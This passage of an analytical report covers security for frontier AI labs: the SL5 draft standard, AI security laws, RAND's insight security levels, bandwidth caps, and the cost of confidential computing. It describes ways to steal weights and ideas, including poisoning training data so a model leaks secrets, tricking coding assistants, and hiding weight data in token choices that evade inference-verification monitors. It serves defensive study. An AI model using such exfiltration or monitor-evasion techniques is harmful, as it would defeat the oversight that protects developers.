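The draft also lists open questions, and Thiergart and colleagues state that new evidence may change the requirements. Companies can therefore see which rules are least settled. A company could, for example, put off buying expensive shielded racks while the Task Force decides whether a weaker specification would do.

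The Task Force's decision to start with slow-to-build items is harder to assess, because mistakes in these rules are the hardest to correct in a later version. If version 0.3 changed where a wall had to go, a company that had followed version 0.1 might have to rebuild an office, whereas an engineer could fix the effects of a mistaken logging rule in an afternoon. The draft's earliest readers therefore have the strongest reason to act on it, but they also run the greatest risk of building the wrong thing.

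NIST expects an overlay to state how long it will remain in effect and which events would trigger an update, but the draft states neither. The chemical programme's guidance shows what can happen when a document has no review deadline. The Task Force could set a yearly review and add triggers such as a successful theft, a major advance in compression or the release of a new generation of chips.

### From March to June 2026

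The Task Force published a web edition of the draft on 4 June 2026. It is still version 0.1 and still has 43 controls. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points readers to a feedback tool on each control's page. An engineer who finds one rule unworkable can comment on it directly, which is easier than responding to a long document.

Most of the substance did not change. The SL5 Task Force listed the same open questions as in March and had not set any bandwidth thresholds. Its *Threat Model* names the same assets to protect.

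The screening rule is an exception. The June text sets out the two vetting paths described in the previous section, which the March text only outlines. It also refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves. However, the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same June edition, still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone. A company would want to know which applies before vetting its researchers.

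Both editions have the same version number, so a contract that required "version 0.1" would leave it unclear which screening text a supplier had to follow. This matters little while the draft is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor. NIST gives even small releases their own number, and doing the same here would solve the problem with almost no extra work.

No later edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a standard, but the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and still has to publish the mapping from IL6.

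### References to security standards in AI law

Lawmakers have begun to require security at AI companies, and they have mostly avoided citing one edition of one standard.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the Code's security chapter requires developers to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, explains that the measures developers need depend on this goal. They include protecting unreleased model weights, preventing unauthorized network access and guarding against insiders.

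The Code also states that managing the most serious risks will often take measures that are "at least the state of the art". The expected level of protection therefore rises when researchers develop a better defence, without anyone having to amend the Code. But it is hard to decide when a new defence has become the state of the art. A company might regard confidential computing on AI chips as experimental while a regulator regards it as available, and neither could look up the answer in a list.

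A rule could instead name a security level. One version of a template for company safety policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called for security that meets at least the goals of RAND's SL3. A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the EU Code and quotes its definition of "state-of-the-art". A company can check itself against SL3 much more easily than against "state-of-the-art". But RAND based its levels on what experts thought attackers could do in 2024, so if a law cited SL3, someone would have to keep the level's measures up to date.

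The Code's drafters also left key performance indicators out of the third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead and added recommendations on how the EU's AI Office should review and adapt the Code. The Code therefore contains fewer figures that could go out of date, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to measure a company's security.

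*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual US defence act, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to apply it to the companies that develop or host them. The framework must draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible, but the section does not name an edition. Congress also asked the department to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

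The section comes close to the SL5 Task Force's aims. Where practicable, requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and suited to different tasks, such as development and hosting. The department must also weigh any slowing of AI development against the security benefits. In principle, it would have to justify a rule that made researchers wait two hours to test a corrected line of code.

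Congress did not tie its reference to NIST to a particular version, but the rule that implements the law might. The department has to put the requirements into its procurement rules or take similar action, and if it does so through CMMC, it would be building on a regulation fixed to revision 2 of SP 800-171. The section required a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and a plan with milestones and measures of effectiveness, but it did not set a schedule for revising the framework once it exists.

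State laws leave more to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they take account of national and international standards and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also review their published frameworks every year. Each company decides which standards to use and when to change them.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, reports that from 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The wording could remain useful for decades because it specifies an outcome. As with the chemical plants, how well the law works will depend largely on whether anyone keeps the guidance current.

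Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. A federal body with that responsibility could make every laboratory adopt a new rule at once, including those that would rather wait. It would also have to decide when laboratories were ready for each new edition, as the Defense Department did in May 2024, and find the staff to review its own rules within ten years of issuing them.

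## What experts judge that stronger protection would cost

No frontier laboratory is known to have operated at the highest security levels, so most available estimates of how much stronger security would burden the people who work under it come from experts. In a study of algorithmic insights that RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists how thieves could take a laboratory's ideas and what would stop them. Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2025 about the obstacles to better security and how government could help. Both groups describe the burdens of stronger security but did not measure them.

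### Why ideas need their own standard

A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, as RAND's 2024 levels require, but it cannot confine an idea this way, because researchers have to write it into code, discuss it and remember it. A thief could get a training recipe from any one of these sources: a program, an internal document or a person who helped develop it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an idea is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product's behaviour. They found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets will be the hardest to steal.

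Whether an idea is worth stealing also depends on whether it works on other models and hardware, and on how long it stays useful. That may be only weeks if rivals are about to find it themselves.

The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, supplement the protection of weights. The study leaves each company to decide which ideas deserve protection and from whom.

### How RAND gathered the judgements

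Twenty specialists took part. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well security measures would work. The RAND team also held eight 45-minute interviews. The team compared the attackers' estimated abilities with the estimated strength of the defences, and adjusted the levels where the two did not match.

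Four participants were experts in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security, three in human intelligence (spying through people), and only one each in AI research and AI safety. The panel was therefore well placed to judge attacks, but less so to judge whether researchers could still work under the defences. The worksheets covered feasibility and effectiveness but not lost hours, so the study's statements about the burden on researchers rest on discussion and the authors' judgement.

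According to the methods chapter, experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. Another chapter, however, describes the experts as scoring attacks from 1 to 5. Under the first method, an attack that half the experts thought feasible would get a middling score, which a reader could mistake for agreement that the attack was moderately difficult. The full scores are unpublished, so readers cannot see which attacks divided the panel.

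### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. The table gives examples of how each category could apply to an idea.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Exploiting an old flaw in a researcher's computer |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | Tricking a researcher into revealing a password |
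| Undermining access controls | 2 | Forging a login by breaking the system that checks it |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a design document |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reproduce restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing out a researcher in conversation at a conference |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a screen through a window |
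| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop over its owner's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Hiding malicious code in an open-source library |

RAND's earlier list for weights supplied 38 of the vectors. The six new ones are:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- getting secrets from former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
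- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence operations as the most serious threat. The experts also judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments conducted in 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries. Testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. A privacy filter on a screen would be a cheap defence, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce filters only at ISL4. They did not rank measures by value for money, so a company at a lower level should look through the higher levels for inexpensive measures it could adopt early.

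### What each level adds

Like RAND's levels for weights, these levels are cumulative. The last column gives the authors' view of the effect on work.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test models kept off the public internet; software that detects intrusions | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks; company control of phones and laptops; exit procedures for leavers; sharing by need | Minimal |
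| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal sensitivity labels; no personal devices or USB drives; limits on screenshots; background checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated production networks; no Wi-Fi; two-person access to the most sensitive ideas; approval for foreign travel; searches on leaving secure areas | Likely to reshape the organization |
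| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | SCIF-standard buildings; cleared staff; no remote work; possibly housing on site | Likely to reshape the organization, with security put ahead of keeping systems running |

According to the paper, many AI companies already meet ISL1 and ISL2 or should want to. The paper compares ISL3 to what defence contractors and other regulated firms already do, so it is achievable, but researchers used to working on personal laptops and browsing the web freely would notice the difference immediately.

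ISL4 extends into employees' private lives. Staff with access to the most sensitive ideas must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews papers and social media posts that might reveal sensitive information. These staff can work remotely only from a few approved offices. Developers who handle sensitive ideas can't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. This restriction would hamper a frontier laboratory less than most companies, because the laboratory could run its own model internally.

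At ISL5, access to certain ideas requires clearance from a single country, or an equivalent check, and the company does not routinely share them with foreign nationals. This is stricter than the SL5 draft, whose private vetting system could admit non-citizens. A laboratory that recruits internationally might have to deny researchers access to ideas they came up with themselves.

Buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks take years to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies to consider preparing now if they might need ISL3 or above within several years. A company that prepares now would pay some of the cost before it knows whether it needs the protection.

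### Weights at level 4 and ideas at level 2

A company can choose different security levels for different assets. The authors briefly suggest that a company might keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The following hypothetical case shows what this company would gain and give up.

Example – A laboratory guards its model more closely than its methods

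In a laboratory of 400 researchers, the 20 who work directly with the weights accept strict limits on copying data and several layers of checks. The other 380 carry encrypted company laptops, work from home and travel to conferences. Everyone shares sensitive results only with the teams that need them.

A foreign intelligence agency spends a year trying to copy a laboratory's model and fails. It then has someone pose as a recruiter and invite one of the laboratory's researchers to dinner. Over two hours, the researcher explains most of a training method that took the laboratory a year to develop. The agency can now use that method to train its own model.

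To reduce this risk, the laboratory considers raising the protection of its insights to level 4. About 300 of the 400 researchers know at least one sensitive method, so the limits on travel and remote work would apply to 15 times as many people as work with the weights.

The split makes sense if the laboratory's methods will soon be out of date, or if the likely thieves lack the computing power to use them. It makes less sense if the laboratory's lead comes mainly from a lasting secret method. The experts considered insiders one of the main threats to ideas, but ISL2 is not designed to stop them, since they belong to the next class of attacker. The laboratory could also choose a level for each idea, keeping most at ISL2 and giving one exceptional training method stronger protection, so that far fewer people would face the strictest rules.

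### Who loses sight of what

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle of protecting ideas. It means that each person sees only the information they need, so a thief who recruits one employee or breaks into one team's computers gets only part of the company's knowledge.

The paper illustrates this with a request at an imaginary company. A training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, on a separate team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

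- **No compartments:** a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.
- **ISL1:** Chen opens the training team's files and reads the recipe there. Any other employee who can log in could do the same.
- **ISL2:** Chen can no longer open the files. Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. The boundary depends mostly on managers' judgement.
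- **ISL3:** each team's work becomes a compartment with a code name, and the computer system enforces the boundary. A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. It travels through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything before.
- **ISL4:** two authorized people must approve the request. The summary carries a marker that can identify Chen if it leaks, and any document she bases on it inherits restrictions on where she can send it.
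- **ISL5:** Chen does not know who works on the training team. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two researchers prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive at an agreed place.

Stronger protection limits what a single breach exposes. At ISL1, one stolen password could expose every team's ideas. At ISL4, an attacker who controlled all the servers in Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the recipe from them beyond the summary. At ISL5, the attacker would need a separate operation against each compartment.

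The authors describe in detail what the attacker loses at each level, but not what Chen loses. They do not estimate how long she waits or consider whether the summary answers her question. From ISL2 upwards, she depends on someone else to guess which details matter to her. If the summary leaves out how the recipe handles duplicated text, for example, she has to ask again. If each exchange took an hour at ISL2 and three days at ISL5, a question that needed four exchanges would take four hours at ISL2 and 12 days at ISL5.

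Researchers who never see another team's work may not realize that it would solve a problem they have. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments can belong to another only if it is closely related, and they may have to wait through a cooling-off period before transferring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

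Much of the disruption depends on where a company draws the boundaries. One suggestion is to separate new model designs from methods of processing training data. This would obstruct anyone who, like Chen, studies how training and data affect each other. Another is to separate general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities. This would probably interrupt fewer ordinary conversations.

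AI tools need access limits too, or Chen could get the recipe from an assistant without any of these approvals. A company could give each compartment its own assistant, but an assistant that knew only one team's code would be less useful. The scenario involves only human researchers, so it leaves out this loss of usefulness, which could be large for a laboratory that automates much of its work.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

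The experts generally agreed on what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that protecting ideas requires fairly sophisticated compartmentalization, and that companies should invest in screening staff, monitoring behaviour and managing departures.

Participants disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were necessary or worth the money. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for protection against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but people also tend to favour the measures they have worked with. The study does not show how much each explanation contributes to the disagreement. The RAND team labelled remarks that seemed influenced by a participant's background or interests, but did not publish how often this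 happened.

Measures that would reduce productivity were highly controversial. Experts on both sides generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense for a particular company. Better measurements of lost time could narrow this disagreement, but they would not establish how much a secret is worth.

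### What laboratories wanted from government

Mitch and colleagues came closer to asking laboratories directly. Between January and March 2025, they held 17 interviews with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community. They asked industry interviewees which of RAND's measures for protecting model weights were hardest to implement, what held them back, and how government could help.

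The sample included relatively few current employees of AI laboratories, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of presidential administration. The authors used the answers to identify where government could help, and did not rank the controls by difficulty. The interviews therefore do not establish which controls laboratories find hardest.

The authors' comparison of standards gives some indirect evidence of how hard the measures would be to implement. They checked 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 against five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several had no detailed standard, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, using four independent layers of defence, and vetting investors. Engineers would have to work out for themselves what counts as doing these things properly. But a missing standard does not prove that a measure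 is hard, since a company might find it easier to vet an investor than to follow a detailed standard for its network.

Mitch and colleagues recommended pilot projects for three technologies: tamper-resistant hardware big enough for frontier models, confidential computing across very large clusters, and devices that limit outgoing data. The pilots would let engineers find out what works before a standards body writes a rule. Mitch and colleagues also warned that if NIST wrote standards too quickly, it might lock in a method before anyone knew which was best.

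Interviewees had clearer complaints about the information they received from government. It was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and so many agencies were involved that companies did not know whom to contact. One industry expert said that agencies shared too much technical detail, which companies could often find on their own. Executives needed broader assessments of, for example, which states were targeting AI laboratories and how seriously, to decide how much to spend on security.

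Some companies had made similar requests in writing. Anthropic, for example, asked for standards for confidential computing, faster security clearances, and classified and unclassified channels for exchanging information with intelligence agencies. Mitch and colleagues proposed a single federal contact for AI laboratories and short declassified extracts that a security team could use without a clearance. The extracts would reach more of the people who need them but give less detail about the threat.

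They also recommended that government red teams, which imitate real attackers, test laboratories' defences. One CISA team spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Government testers can also use classified intelligence about how foreign states operate. A laboratory might still refuse, for fear of exposing its secrets or inviting more regulation. The authors suggested starting with exercises in which the testers and the laboratory's security staff work together openly. However, CISA's red team lost staff in early 2025, so it might struggle to take on more work.

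One of their proposals for vetting staff was that laboratories submit the names of applicants for sensitive roles to a federal agency and receive a simple pass or fail. A similar programme for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a check could let a private company benefit from government records without seeing them. It could also block an innocent researcher because of an outdated record, and it might miss an employee who was merely careless or short of money.

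## What measurements show about the cost of technical controls

Several groups have measured how much confidential computing slows AI chips, and others have tested ways to catch stolen data hidden in a model's answers. The SL5 draft requires a limit on outbound bandwidth but lets each company set it, and most of the burden of that limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### How low a bandwidth cap has to be

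The time a thief needs to copy out a model is the size of its weights divided by the cap on outbound data. Copying a 1-terabyte model takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second and about three years at 10 kilobytes a second. A company that might need several months to discover an intruder would want a cap close to 10 kilobytes a second.

The cap also limits honest traffic. Plain text takes up roughly 4 bytes per token, which gives the following trade-off.

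| Cap | Text that can leave | Time to copy out 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 250,000 tokens a second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 25,000 tokens a second | 116 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 2,500 tokens a second | 3 years |

The lowest cap still allows 216 million tokens to leave in a day. Split evenly among 500 researchers, that is about 430,000 tokens each, or roughly 300,000 words, more than anyone could read in a day. The cap would therefore suit a laboratory whose researchers mostly read the model's answers themselves.

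Automated research could use up the allowance much faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes that one AI chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second, so two busy chips could use up the whole allowance. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents in its weight enclave would have to keep most of the text they generate inside.

A public service could not work under this cap. In the same paper's example, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity would generate 400 million tokens a second, 160,000 times the cap. If all that traffic carried stolen weights instead of text, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take about ten minutes.

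A company has to recalculate the cap whenever the size of its model or its need for output changes. Raising the cap from 10 to 100 kilobytes a second to give researchers ten times as much output, for example, would cut the time needed to copy a 1-terabyte model from three years to 116 days.

A thief who compresses a model's weights first needs less time to upload them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger but still describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

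Compression can help the defender too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a company could compress its model's answers and set a tighter cap. If compression reduced each token from 4 bytes to 1, for example, 2,500 tokens a second would need only 2.5 kilobytes a second, and copying the 1-terabyte model would take more than 12 years. The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the user.

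The cap has to apply to all copies of a model combined. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. An attacker inside four enclaves, each with its own cap of 10 kilobytes a second, could copy a 1-terabyte model in about nine and a half months, compared with about three years from a single enclave.

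### Checking answers for hidden data

A company that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of text, but it can make it harder to smuggle data out in that text. To write an answer, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker who controls the server can instead choose tokens that encode data. If "big" and "large" would both fit, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice who receives it can decode the hidden data.

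Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this attack:

1. The company records every prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the server's random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the answers and recalculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
3. The security team investigates suspicious mismatches.

Uncompromised servers produce mismatches too. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs. An attacker can hide data in these near-ties.

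Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters (learned numbers), using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They calculated the most information any thief could send using only tokens the check would accept. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

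The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1%, but the introduction gives 0.01%. If these rates apply to individual tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain five false alarms on average at a rate of 1%. At 0.01%, about one answer in 20 would contain a false alarm. A security team might cope with the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would soon ignore the alarms.

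Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much computing power the checks would add but did not measure it in a running service. Checking takes less computing power than writing because the trusted server can process a finished answer all at once, while the original server had to produce it one token at a time. They estimate that this makes checking three to five times as efficient for short texts. If checking took a quarter as much computing power as writing and the company checked one answer in ten, it would need about 2.5% more computing power. It would also have to store the records securely and protect the trusted server from the same attacker. Researchers would notice little of this, since the check can run after the model has answered.

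### How well the check works against a determined thief

A later paper, *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), reports that an attacker who chooses prompts carefully can double the amount of hidden data, which reduces the slowdown from 200 times to about 100.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, looked at how to turn suspicious tokens into an alarm. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers in their tests contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. They keep a running score instead. The score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

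1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a chosen kind and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200.

For instance, suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, the score tends to shrink. If an attack causes the mismatch in half of all answers, the score reaches 200 after about 13 answers. The real system averages seven such scores, each for mismatches of a different severity. The chance that it raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

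Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each test. Only the second kind knew the seed, so it could limit its hidden data to places where a genuine rounding error was plausible.

| Model | Attacker without the seed | Attacker with the seed, at the highest leak rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Caught every time, typically after 6 answers | Caught every time |
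| OLMoE-1B-7B | Caught every time, typically after 10 answers | Caught in 1.7% of streams |
| Qwen3-32B | Caught every time, typically after 9 answers | Caught every time |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Caught every time, typically after 14 answers | Never caught |

None of these tests produced a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier method, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That method flagged nearly all the honest streams and missed every attack by the thief without the seed. The comparison is a little harsh to the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm.

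The attacker with the seed is more worrying for a company that fears foreign states. A server normally needs the seed to choose its tokens, so an intruder with full control of the server could probably read it. The new method failed against this attacker on the same model for which the earlier study reported a 200-fold slowdown, although the attacker still sent data slowly, at about 0.03 bits per token.

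Whether a leak of 0.03 bits per token is slow enough depends on how much data the thief wants. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A 1-terabyte model would need more than 250 trillion tokens, which a very large service could produce in about a week but a small one might never produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* assumes a higher rate of 0.1 bits per token and calculates that its 200,000-chip cluster could leak 1 terabyte in less than three days despite the checks.

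That calculation describes the worst case, in which the thief receives every answer the cluster produces. Most answers go to ordinary customers. A thief who received only 1% of the answers would need about 230 days, so limiting how much text any one customer can buy would slow the theft.

It might be better to remove the rounding differences that help the thief hide. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that a checker can reproduce a server's calculations exactly, including the rounding, if the server records enough about how it ran them. The server did not need the slower settings normally used to make results repeatable, and the checker could use a different type of Nvidia chip.

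Keeping a check accurate also takes work. The guarantee from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same. A company that updates its software every week might have to collect new honest answers and recalibrate the alarm each time.

### Confidential computing when a model answers questions

In the confidential computing systems that researchers have tested, the host's processor and the AI chip each have a protected area, and data moving between the two is encrypted.

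Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that Nvidia's B300 chip multiplied large tables of numbers, the main operation in AI models, at 99.8% of its normal speed. But when the chip ran a model that answered questions, it completed 13% to 27% less work per second.

Most of the performance loss comes from moving data and instructions between the processor and the chip. Each transfer adds a fixed delay, so the delays add up in a program that makes many small transfers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an extra 12 microseconds for each instruction sent to a B200 chip. In one artificial test, the processor sent about 180 separate instructions for every step of the model's work, and each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When the processor bundled the instructions, each step took only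 4% longer.

Published figures vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found speed losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100 chip, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but these are percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses were 15% and 17.5%.

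Two studies found much larger losses. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100's memory, which means moving a lot of encrypted data. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested the H200 and found overhead was highest for short inputs and small batches.

| Study | Chip | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering prompts | 4–8% |
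| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering prompts at a steady rate | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Answering prompts while swapping models | 31–41% |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | Answering prompts | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Answering prompts, before improvements | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Answering prompts with well-tuned software | 1–3% |
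| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Answering prompts with standard software | 30–40% |

Better software can recover much of the loss. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of it in one test by changing a single setting. That setting normally saves time by preparing the next step while data from the last one is still being transferred, but with protection on, the transfers had to wait for each other anyway.

Even with well-tuned software, the loss varies by task. In one series of tests on eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of about 14% when the model wrote 256-token answers and about 1% when it wrote 2,048-token answers. Most of the loss comes from reading the prompt, when the chips exchange a lot of encrypted data, and a longer answer spreads that loss over more tokens. A company that uses its model to sort millions of documents with one-word labels can therefore expect a bigger loss than one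 that uses it to write reports.

Both teams work for confidential computing vendors, which have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Yin and Wang ran many of their tests only once because they had the B300s for a limited time, so the small differences they measured might not be real, though the large ones probably are.

### Training on several chips

Training is harder to protect without a large slowdown because the chips have to encrypt and decrypt every update they exchange. An early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that protected training on four chips took on average 8.7 times as long as unprotected training, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest model tested. Sending the updates in fewer, larger batches cut the figure for GPT-2-XL to about three times.

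Nvidia had not yet released the software for running this kind of training with real protection, so Lee and colleagues imitated that protection with their own encryption programs. For GPT-2-XL, each chip also processed only one training example at a time, so it did little calculation between exchanges.

Asad and Grunseid later measured the actual slowdown on eight B200 chips and found it was far smaller. Each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters, and 11% longer for a model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters at a time. The first model's slowdown rose to 24% when the chips used FP8, a less precise number format that speeds up calculations.

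If training took 13% longer, a 90-day run would need about 12 more days. A company could avoid the delay by buying more chips, but its researchers might then have a smaller computing budget.

Applying this figure to a frontier model would be risky. All eight chips were in one host computer, while frontier developers train on thousands of chips spread over many hosts. With confidential computing switched on, the network equipment in Asad and Grunseid's system could not write directly to a chip's memory, so data going to another host would have to take a slower route through both hosts' processors. They did not measure this delay. A planned industry standard would avoid the slower route by letting network equipment join the protected area, but it needs hardware and software that were not yet available for their system.

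### Protections that nobody has priced

The chips in these tests also lack some of the protection that SL5 would require. They still rely partly on the host's processor for protection, and Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to get data out.

Physical attacks are another gap. Yin and Wang explain that access rules protect the memory on Nvidia's chips but its contents are not encrypted. This is one reason the chips run at almost full speed, but it also means that someone who can probe the memory might be able to read the weights, which the draft's tamper protection is meant to prevent.

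On the B300, the host runs the software that controls the network between chips, and customers cannot verify that software remotely. This falls short of the SL5 draft, under which the chips would not have to trust the host.

The slowdowns were therefore measured on a weaker system. Some of the missing features, such as checking a signature on every small program the chip runs, could increase the slowdown, while others might reduce it. For example, if the chip no longer depended on the host's processor for protection, engineers might find a faster way to move data between the two.

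### The time people lose

These benchmarks measure computer performance. None recorded how long people waited for logins, access requests, code reviews or signatures, or compared how much research a team completed under different levels of security. A 13% slowdown in a chip could delay a researcher by most of a morning or not at all, depending on when it happens.

Example – An overnight run and a day of corrections

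If a researcher starts a ten-hour training run at 6 p.m., a 13% slowdown delays the finish from 4 a.m. to 5:18 a.m. The researcher is asleep at both times and so loses no working time.

Yin and Wang found that a model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with the usual software, and 8.4 seconds with faster loading software that they wrote. A researcher who had to reload the model 20 times in one day while debugging would wait 96 minutes with the usual software and less than three minutes with theirs.

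If the second researcher worked in a weight enclave, every correction would also have to wait for testing and signing, and improving the chips would not shorten that wait.

Confidential computing is also likely to be slowest in exploratory work. Asad and Grunseid got their best results by bundling a model's instructions in advance, which suits a finished product that does the same thing millions of times. Researchers trying out new ideas often run instructions one at a time because such code is easier to change and inspect, so their loss may be closer to 30% to 40% than to 1% to 3%.

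Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing in protected mode because the traces could reveal what is in the chip's memory. An engineer who wanted to know why a training program was slow would have to run it without protection, perhaps on a less sensitive model, and hope that the same problem appeared. Asad and Grunseid had to do some of their own investigation with the chip in a special debugging mode, which slowed it further.

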